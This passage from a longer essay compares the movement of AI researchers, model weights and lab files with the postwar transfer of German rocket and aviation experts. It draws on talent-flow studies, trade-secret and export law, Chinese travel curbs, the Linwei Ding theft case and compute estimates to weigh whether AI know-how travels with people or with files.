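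A researcher also has skill, such as noticing early that training is going wrong and guessing why. The gyroscope experts Magnus and Hoch used such skill to find the fault in the V-2s at Kapustin Yar. A rival could learn a particular fix from her in a short conversation, but it would have to employ her to benefit from her skill.

### Comparisons with Paperclip

Few writers seem to have compared the recruitment of AI researchers with Paperclip in print, and they draw different conclusions. Jeremy Neufeld, in *Launching Project Paperclip 2.0 to Recruit Top Scientists*, treats Paperclip as a model. He works on immigration policy at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and is not the rocket historian Michael Neufeld. He wants a government office to identify leading foreign scientists in fields such as AI, send scouts to persuade them to move, and offer permanent residence to about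 80 of them a year. He hopes this would strengthen the United States and deprive China of their help. Congress would have to authorise the office, but he thinks the Defense Department could start with visas it already has and mostly doesn't use.

Jeremy Neufeld's main example counts against his argument. Erdal Arikan, a Turkish engineer with a doctorate from MIT, went home and invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data. The Chinese company Huawei then used them in 5G mobile networks. Neufeld argues that the United States could have prevented this by recruiting Arikan. But Arikan published his method in a journal, and Huawei could use it while he was still in Turkey. To stop Huawei, an American employer would have had to keep the codes secret as well as hire him.

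He also credits Paperclip's scientists with winning the space race, overlooking the thousands of Americans who worked with them at Huntsville. His plan to select a few outstanding individuals is closer to the arrival of the refugee chemists than to that of von Braun's group, which was a cross-section of an organisation.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use Paperclip to support a very different policy. They want governments to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks. They cite the programme, under its earlier name of Overcast, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. Their draft agreement would also have governments monitor where former AI researchers work. They think this may be feasible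 because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

Paperclip is a weak precedent for stopping research, because it mostly paid Germans to continue their research. Scher and colleagues cite a better one, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs.

Other sources mention Paperclip only in passing. The newsletter Noahpinion, in *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?*, discusses an essay by Caleb Watney that lists Paperclip alongside Jewish refugees and Soviet defectors as cases in which the United States gained from its rivals' losses. The essay is about skilled immigration in general, and the newsletter doubts that the United States could drain China of talent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses AI scientists, but compares them with the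 immigrants who worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme.

### What an offer can tell us

AI companies behave as if individual experts matter. *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Meta has offered bonuses of $100 million to hire experts from other companies. One founder claimed that Meta had offered $1.25 billion over four years. These are second-hand reports of offers, so we can't tell from them what anyone accepted.

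A job offer shows only what an employer believes a person is worth, and the employer may be wrong. In 1946 Britain hired Johannes Schmidt as a rocket expert, although he had spent the war working on submarines. Even an employer who has judged correctly may be paying for general ability rather than knowledge of a rival's methods, or may want to weaken the rival by depriving it of that person.

The best reply is that AI companies can judge a recruit's value better than officials could in 1945. Paperclip's recruiters hired strangers from a defeated country with public money. AI companies hire from one another repeatedly, can see within months what each recruit contributes, and pay for their own mistakes. If recruits kept proving useless, the offers should fall.

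This is a good reason to think the researchers are valuable, but it doesn't show whether they bring their old employer's methods with them. To find that out, someone would have to follow a method from one company to another.

### Following people between companies

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tracks how AI workers moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. The researchers started with a database of about 535 million employment records. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms connected with AI, then counted how often people left an AI job at one company for a job at another. They covered companies listed on stock exchanges in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

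They found that the top tenth of recruiting companies received a growing share of these people's moves, from 55.8 per cent in 2010 to 73.0 per cent in 2022. For other jobs, the top tenth's share stayed at around 83 per cent, so AI hiring was becoming more like the rest of the market, which was already more concentrated. But the leading companies changed more often in AI hiring. In the United States, about 73 per cent of the most central companies in AI hiring kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 90 per cent for other jobs.

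To decide which companies were central, the researchers used PageRank, a method first developed for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from companies that themselves score highly. Apart from a small amount that every company gets, its score is the sum of what it receives from each company it hires from:

score received = 0.85 × the other company's score × the share of that company's departing AI staff who join

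So if ten people leave a rival's AI jobs and four of them join a company, that company receives 0.85 × 0.4, or about a third, of the rival's score.

Companies with higher scores were worth more the following year, even after the researchers allowed for their assets and number of AI staff. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's score, measured on a logarithmic scale, went with a market value about 2.3 per cent higher. The researchers also matched each company whose ranking had suddenly jumped with a similar company whose ranking had not. The companies that jumped were later worth about 10 per cent more than their matches. The evidence on whether they also earned higher profits was inconclusive.

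One explanation is that the recruits brought valuable know-how. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies can learn from the people they hire, depending on the circumstances of the move. But a company with good prospects would attract both researchers and investors, even if the researchers brought no secrets. They acknowledge this, and say that financial results do not directly measure the transfer of knowledge. Their study shows that people moved and that the companies they joined did well on the stock market, but it doesn't show that knowledge moved with them.

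The study is also a poor guide to the laboratories where the question matters most. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, so a move from either to Meta would not count, nor would a move to China. The researchers classified each move by the job the person left, so someone who gave up AI research to become a manager elsewhere counts as a transfer of AI talent. The analysis stops in 2022, when the boom that followed ChatGPT had hardly begun.

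Li and colleagues suggest linking people's earlier experience to the patents and products of their new employers. This would resemble the study of refugee chemists, but patents would not include the methods that AI companies keep secret.

### Laws about what people know

American law can treat a conversation as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in California is treated as exporting it to that employee's country, and may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States or information that is already public.

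Scher and colleagues list the rule among the laws a government could use to contain AI research. It currently seems better suited to chips than to AI models, because it applies only to technology the government controls. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an American control introduced in January 2025 would have covered models trained with a very large amount of computing, but the government rescinded it that May.

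Companies rely mainly on confidentiality. An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement can leave but must not reveal or use her employer's secrets, and trade-secret law imposes much the same duty without a contract. She can generally still use the skill and experience she gained there. Experience and secrets are often hard to tell apart, and catching someone using a secret is harder. The researcher who remembers the twenty possible fixes could steer her new team towards the right one without explaining how she knew.

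Trade-secret lawsuits tend to focus on copied files because copying is much easier to prove than what someone remembers. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets. Much of the complaint concerned files that departing employees had allegedly copied. OpenAI denied the accusations. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it did not describe any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to revise it. The case is evidence that xAI feared losing its methods when staff left. It is weak evidence for know-how that only a person can carry, since copied files can be useful to someone who has never met their author.

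A non-compete clause goes further and stops an employee from joining a rival for a fixed period. It keeps her skill from the rival as well as her secrets, and the employer doesn't have to prove what she remembers. But California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, enforces almost none of them. Other states' rules vary, and a 2024 federal rule that would have banned most non-competes nationwide never took effect.

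Where companies can use these clauses, even a short delay might protect them, because AI methods change quickly. The Germans' isolation on Gorodomlya had a similar effect, since much of what they knew was out of date by the time they went home.

### Chinese limits on travel

China has gone furthest in treating AI staff as people who might take technology abroad. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the first reported step to March 2025, when the authorities advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Their concerns included data leaks and American companies recruiting the executives.

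The advice had become a requirement for some people by May 2026. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, in The Straits Times, cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources as saying that selected founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state firms in this way, but extending the practice to private companies was unusual. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank.

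In September the same news agency reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). The sources were again unnamed, and the ministry in charge did not reply to questions. The government has apparently not published who is affected or how they are chosen.

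China has published separate rules on exit bans in *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* ("State Council regulations on the administration of exit and entry", Xinhua, 2026). If a Chinese citizen breaks the rules on exporting technology in a way that might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, the commerce ministry and other departments can forbid that person to leave. The regulations set no time limit for this ban, although two other kinds of ban in the same article of the regulations last between six months and three years. Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but can withhold the explanation if giving it might harm national security.

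These rules took effect on 15 September. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that only actual cases would show outsiders how widely China meant to apply them.

The rules may soon cover more AI work. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. These include the weights and source code of the most advanced models and methods for training them more efficiently. The draft was still open for comment that month, but ChinaTalk reports that companies already had to register exports of these technologies. If the government adopts the list, an engineer who breaks the new controls could presumably face an exit ban.

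The draft would also make companies get a licence before a foreign buyer takes control of a listed technology. The government had already faced this problem with Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for about $2 billion. It ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. Officials wanted to protect the technology, but they evidently also cared where the founders were.

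### Recruits who can say no

The Chinese limits and the deemed-export rule deny know-how to other countries, while confidentiality agreements and non-compete clauses deny it to other companies. The large offers are closer to exploitation, although a company that hires a rival's best researcher benefits from denying her to the rival even if it gives her little to do.

AI researchers have far more choice than the Germans had. The Soviet Union deported its German specialists, and even the Paperclip recruits began in military custody. An American AI researcher can turn down an offer, resign or start her own company. Even a Chinese engineer who needs permission to travel can presumably change employers at home.

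Researchers' freedom to change jobs makes it harder to keep know-how from rivals, because a government or company has to persuade people to stay. It also makes their moves better evidence of where they think their skills are most useful than the moves of specialists deported after the war, who did not choose where to work. However, a researcher may choose a job for the salary.

AI researchers may also be able to publish, which no employee of NII-88 could do freely. Once a method is public, a rival can learn about it without its author, so keeping her from leaving achieves little. Companies can require staff to keep their methods secret, but they may then struggle to recruit people who want other scientists to read their work.

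### Restricting movement or attracting talent

If know-how moves with people, a foreign researcher can bring some into a country and later take some away. In *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, Zwetsloot writes that countries receiving Chinese researchers therefore face "dueling incentives". Their universities and companies benefit from the researchers, but their governments worry about losing technology to China.

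People who favour restrictions want to limit what a hostile state can learn through an employee. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts in AI and security, includes background checks designed for staff with access to sensitive AI systems. But the experts did not rank checks on staff among the ten most important measures. Two of those ten would use special hardware to protect weights and other files, so the experts apparently considered files the more urgent problem.

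On the other side, Simon (2026) argues in a brief for the Quincy Institute that restrictions risk weakening the American supply of talent more than they harm China, because the United States has kept so many of the Chinese students and researchers it attracts. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, also conclude that American strength in AI was built on Chinese talent. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91 percent of Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. According to Zwetsloot, Chinese officials see this as a serious obstacle.

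Restrictions can also drive away people who have done nothing wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a survey in which 60 per cent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave. Jeremy Neufeld wants some protection against spies in his recruitment programme, but warns that a culture of suspicion would put off the people the programme was trying to hire.

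The figure of 91 per cent is reassuring if the main concern is skill, because a country that trains ten researchers and keeps nine has kept most of their skill. It is less reassuring about secrets, because the one who leaves could reveal a method that the other nine also know. So someone who worries mainly about secrets has a stronger reason to restrict access than someone who thinks a laboratory's strength lies in the skill of its staff. But the restrictions could be narrow, since few foreign researchers need to know a company's most valuable methods.

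China faces the same choice with its own engineers. The Straits Times notes that travel limits could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers who want an international career may decide to go abroad earlier. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese researchers already abroad may be less willing to return. Serov kept the 1946 deportation secret so that nobody could leave first. China's travel limits have been public knowledge since May 2026, so engineers who are not yet subject to them and want to leave have a reason to do so soon.

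## The view that AI knowledge is easier to take without people

The Americans had to assemble each V-2 they launched at White Sands from damaged parts, and the flight destroyed it. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file of weights. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and anyone with suitable chips and software can run it as often as they like.

Copying is also quick. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up 16 bits of storage. On a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying the file takes:

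1,000,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours

Suppose the file of model weights is 2,000 gigabytes and each chip can hold 100 gigabytes. The weights would fill 20 chips, and another ten should leave enough room for the model's working data. In 1945, by contrast, the US Army received its first trainload of V-2 parts and then needed almost 11 months to reach its first launch. The difference is large enough that other plausible file and chip sizes wouldn't change the comparison.

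An AI company probably also has a fuller record of its work than Peenemünde did. A drawing showed the dimension an engineer had settled on, but usually not the ones he had tried first. An AI company can log every training run, including the failures, and keep the messages in which staff argue about what went wrong. If a team had tested twenty possible fixes, a thief might learn from the logs which one worked, without hiring anyone. The thief could also search the files by computer and have a language model translate and summarise them, so the files need not go unread as the American microfilm did.

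### Four things a rival might get

The following example is a thought experiment that nobody has tested. Suppose one company has the best AI model, and a rival with competent engineers and some chips is a year behind. The rival then obtains one of four things.

| What the rival obtains | Could it run the model? | Could it train the model again? | Could it improve on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Yes, probably within days | No | A little, by training the copy further |
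| Code and documents | No | Yes, with enough chips and data | Somewhat, by following up unfinished ideas |
| Ten researchers | No | Something close to it, after rewriting much of the code | Yes, in the parts they know |
| The whole team | No | Yes, after rewriting the code | Yes, if it also has enough chips |

With only the weights, the rival would be like the American pilots who took over the Me 262s at Lechfeld and learned to fly the jets but could not have built one. The rival's engineers could read all the weights exactly and still not know what data and settings had produced them, just as an engineer can't tell from a turbine blade how the maker cast it. But the rival could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed, while the pilots had fewer than 30 aircraft. Unlike a jet, a capable model can also help develop its successor by writing code and running experiments.

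With the code and documents, the rival would be more like Courtaulds, which still needed the Dormagen technicians. A training run, like a chemical plant, depends on many settings at once. But visitors wrote the British reports after touring someone else's plant, whereas the AI company's own engineers wrote its code, which has to include the settings for the computers to run it. The rival would have most trouble with things outside the files, since it might not have the training data, or the company might have written the code for chips the rival couldn't buy.

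Ten researchers who joined an AI rival would resemble the ten German rocket engineers who came to Britain in November 1946. They could explain their own work, but not everything known in a large organisation. The Germans had no large missile to build, however, while the AI researchers would have a model to work on from the first day and colleagues who already knew the subject.

An AI team that resigned together would resemble von Braun's group in Texas, which had most of its know-how but built no large new missile until the Army gave it one to develop. But the Army had also captured the group's rockets and papers, while AI researchers who resign have to leave their files behind. They would need to rewrite their code from memory, which is a lot of work but much less than building a new Peenemünde.

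A rival that wanted to use the model at once would therefore do best with the weights, but would probably prefer the team if it wanted to lead the field in three years.

### The Google engineer's files

A recent criminal case shows how easily an employee can take files. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his own cloud account. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says the material covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

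In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, seven counts of each. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. In September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

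One engineer was able to copy confidential files for almost a year without being an expert spy. Chhabria's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at the sentencing he described it as a "systematic, brazen effort".

We can learn much less from the case about whether the files would have been enough. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's company about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". But the same sentence began with a claim of experience with that platform, so Ding was offering investors his own know-how as well as the files. He was also raising money, which gave him a reason to make the job sound easy. His lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material, according to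 Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). If he never built the supercomputer, we can't tell whether he could have.

The lawyers also argued that a large number of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about who had access, a rival could have learned some of the contents by hiring any of those people.

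Most of what Ding took may have been of little value. Infobae, citing earlier Reuters coverage, reports that he took about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. That is under 1 per cent, close to the share of German industrial papers that American officials expected to be worth filming. This is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's description of the 2,000 pages as containing trade secrets. The files also concerned chips, the part of AI that is hardest to copy from files, because even a perfect description of a chip is no use without a factory that can make it.

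### Four months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models without contacting the people who trained them. They are the clearest evidence that a working model can be transferred without its makers, although the developers usually supply software and instructions that a thief might not have.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones, whose weights the developers keep private, by about four months. Any secrets the closed developers had were evidently not keeping others far behind. The others could have caught up in at least four ways, and the estimate does not distinguish between them.

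The developers of open-weight models may have read about the methods in published papers, hired people from the closed laboratories, or found the methods independently, as Robert Jones did with the swept wing. They may also have used distillation, which means training their own models on a closed model's answers to large numbers of questions. Distillation requires neither stolen files nor new staff.

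Only the hiring explanation requires people to move. Hiring also seems too slow to explain everything, because a researcher has to resign, start a new job and wait for a training run to finish, although if researchers change jobs constantly, a company doesn't have to wait for any particular one. To tell the explanations apart, someone would need to check whether a developer's models improved after specific hires, or whether they fell behind when closed companies made it harder to collect answers from their models.

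The gap between released models may also be smaller than the gap between laboratories, because companies can keep their best models to themselves. The developers of open-weight models have skilled engineers and many chips of their own. Their success shows, as Boeing's use of the German wing data did, that competent organisations can catch up quickly, but a beginner might not.

If the four-month estimate is right, it limits what a thief gains by stealing a model already on sale, because a rival could wait about four months and download something similar for free. An unreleased model, or a method nobody else had found, would be worth more.

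### When the model does the research

The 1940s specialists took their tacit knowledge with them because nobody could copy a person. An AI model may also have skills that nobody can put into words, but anyone who copies the weights copies those skills.

In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) describe programs that play games or prove theorems. A neural network suggests moves or proof steps, the rules of the game or a proof-checking program determine whether the result is correct, and training uses that result to adjust the network. The checker can confirm a finished proof but can't tell which of the countless possible steps is worth trying. The network learns to judge that, and its judgement is stored in weights that nobody can interpret as a set of rules. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the tacit part of the work has moved into the machine rather than disappeared.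 They also promote a type of computer memory that already has a commercial version, which gives them some interest in finding fault with ordinary models, but this conclusion does not depend on the product.

AI companies already use their models for a good deal of their own work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1 per cent in February. These are the company's own figures, and its own models made the ratings for the research figure.

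If the figures are roughly right, someone who stole Claude's weights would get part of Anthropic's research staff as well as its product. The thief would also find more in the company's files, because people generally exchange instructions and results with a model in writing, whereas two engineers at a test stand could settle a problem in a few spoken words and leave no record.

Researchers may also have less know-how to take with them when they leave. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without help. A laboratory whose staff relied on models in this way would gradually have more of its know-how in files rather than in people.

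But the share of code that a model writes is a poor measure of how much know-how it has. Suppose a model does 80 of the 100 days of work in a project. The other 20 might include deciding what to build and noticing when results look wrong. A thief who stole the model but had no one to do that work would have less than four-fifths of a finished project, and possibly nothing useful. Missiles have the same problem, because the failure of one essential part can make the whole missile fail.

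Chuma and colleagues add that AI can produce results that nobody understands. In July 2026 someone announced a counterexample, found with the help of an AI model, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Anyone can check it with a short calculation. But the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that people who get results by prompting a model often can't answer questions about them or give talks, and that few newcomers join the field as a result. Such results are easy to copy, but someone who has only the result may learn little about how to find the next one.

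### What experts tell one another

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, thinks models miss much of what experts know. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific knowledge begins in conversation within small groups who trust one another. Scientists write down only some of it, and only later.

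One example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs on short pulses of high voltage. Many scientists tried to build one from circuit diagrams. They naturally put the capacitor, which was heavy and about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which mattered because a long wire resists sudden changes in current. A scientist who had spent time with such a group would probably copy the arrangement, even without knowing why it worked. The explanation reached the written literature only later.

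Somebody eventually wrote this knowledge down, but by then the experts had moved on to new problems and had not yet written down what they knew about those. If Collins and Thorne are right, a thief who copied every document in an AI laboratory would still miss its staff's newest knowledge, which is the most useful for the next model.

Collins also sent some of the physicists a well-written paper that challenged the standard way of detecting gravitational waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised a type of argument that their field had stopped taking seriously. A newcomer would have had trouble telling this from the paper alone.

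*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) later showed what can happen to a model without this judgement. The researchers gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe papers on the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. They did the same with ten papers on gravitational waves. Physicists marked ordinary ChatGPT's answers on the constant at 6 or more out of 10, but gave nearly all the altered version's answers 0 or 1.

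A thief's model might similarly rely on an internal report that everyone in the laboratory had stopped believing. But Collins and colleagues told their model to trust the papers, while a thief would presumably tell his to be sceptical. Later messages in the archive might also show that the staff had abandoned the idea.

Collins and Thorne allow for the opposite view. They count emails and text messages as part of the conversation once people have got to know each other in person, and AI companies store many of these messages. They also expect models to be able to learn from speech soon, if they can't already. They think this would be dangerous, because a scientific community controls who takes part in its discussions, while a model could learn from anyone's speech. This would be less of a problem for a company that recorded its own meetings, since it already decides who attends. But even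 after 45 years among physicists, Collins could not judge everything as they would, because he had never trained as one, and a model that learned only from speech might have the same difficulty.

*The Relic Condition* (2026) goes further and argues that experts' published work already exposes much of their tacit knowledge. It uses Collins's own distinction between knowledge that nobody has bothered to state, knowledge in the body, and knowledge that belongs to a community. It argues that institutions mainly pay academics to review, teach and advise, and that these tasks depend heavily on the first kind, which a model can extract from the academics' writing. If that is true of scholars, it should apply even more to AI researchers whose employer keeps their drafts and messages, although deciding which experiment to run next is a different task from reviewing a paper.

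Collins and Thorne are less convincing when they argue that models seem to get cleverer only because people have written down more of what they know or corrected the models by hand. That doesn't easily explain the Jacobian counterexample, since nobody had written the answer down. The counterexample doesn't refute their main point, though, because a model can solve an algebra problem without hearing what researchers say to one another in a laboratory.

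### Building the next model

Running today's model also takes far fewer chips than training its successor. A common rule of thumb says that training takes about six calculations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training data. For the model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² weights × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations

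If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 20,000 chips would finish the training in a little under six months. The 30 chips that could run the stolen copy would need more than 300 years. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the 30 chips would use 45 kilowatts and the 20,000 would use 30 megawatts, enough to power a town. Barnett and Scher (2025) likewise say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of advanced chips.

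AI therefore depends on chips and power much as rockets and jets depended on factories and suppliers. A rival with the weights, the code and even the researchers, but few chips, would be in the position of Kurt Tank in India, who designed a fast fighter but could not get the engine it needed. The rival might be able to rent chips, though, which is easier than founding an engine industry.

The need for chips is a good reason to doubt that stolen files are enough, but it does not show that researchers are necessary, because a rival that hired the whole team would need chips too. If the rival already has chips, whether the files are enough again depends on what its own engineers know.

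Anyone who took AI knowledge without the people would need to know which small experiments to trust. Nobody can afford to try every idea at full size, so researchers test ideas on small models and guess which ones will still work on a large one. Langley's engineers had a similar problem with their wind-tunnel slots. A laboratory's records would contain many of these guesses and their outcomes. A good engineer or model might learn to guess well from them, but nobody seems to have tested this publicly.

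Barnett and Scher's open research questions include how long a country would take to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI, depending on where it started. They also ask how developers can protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let them train better models. Without an answer to the first question, we can't say how many months a particular theft would save.

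A thief might also avoid having to build the next model. In 1945 the Allies captured the work of organisations that had shut down, so there was no newer German missile to take the following year. An AI laboratory keeps working, and a rival with lasting access to its computers could copy each new model as it appeared. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as their top priority. If the laboratory cut off the rival's access, the rival would have only its last copy and whatever its own staff had learned.
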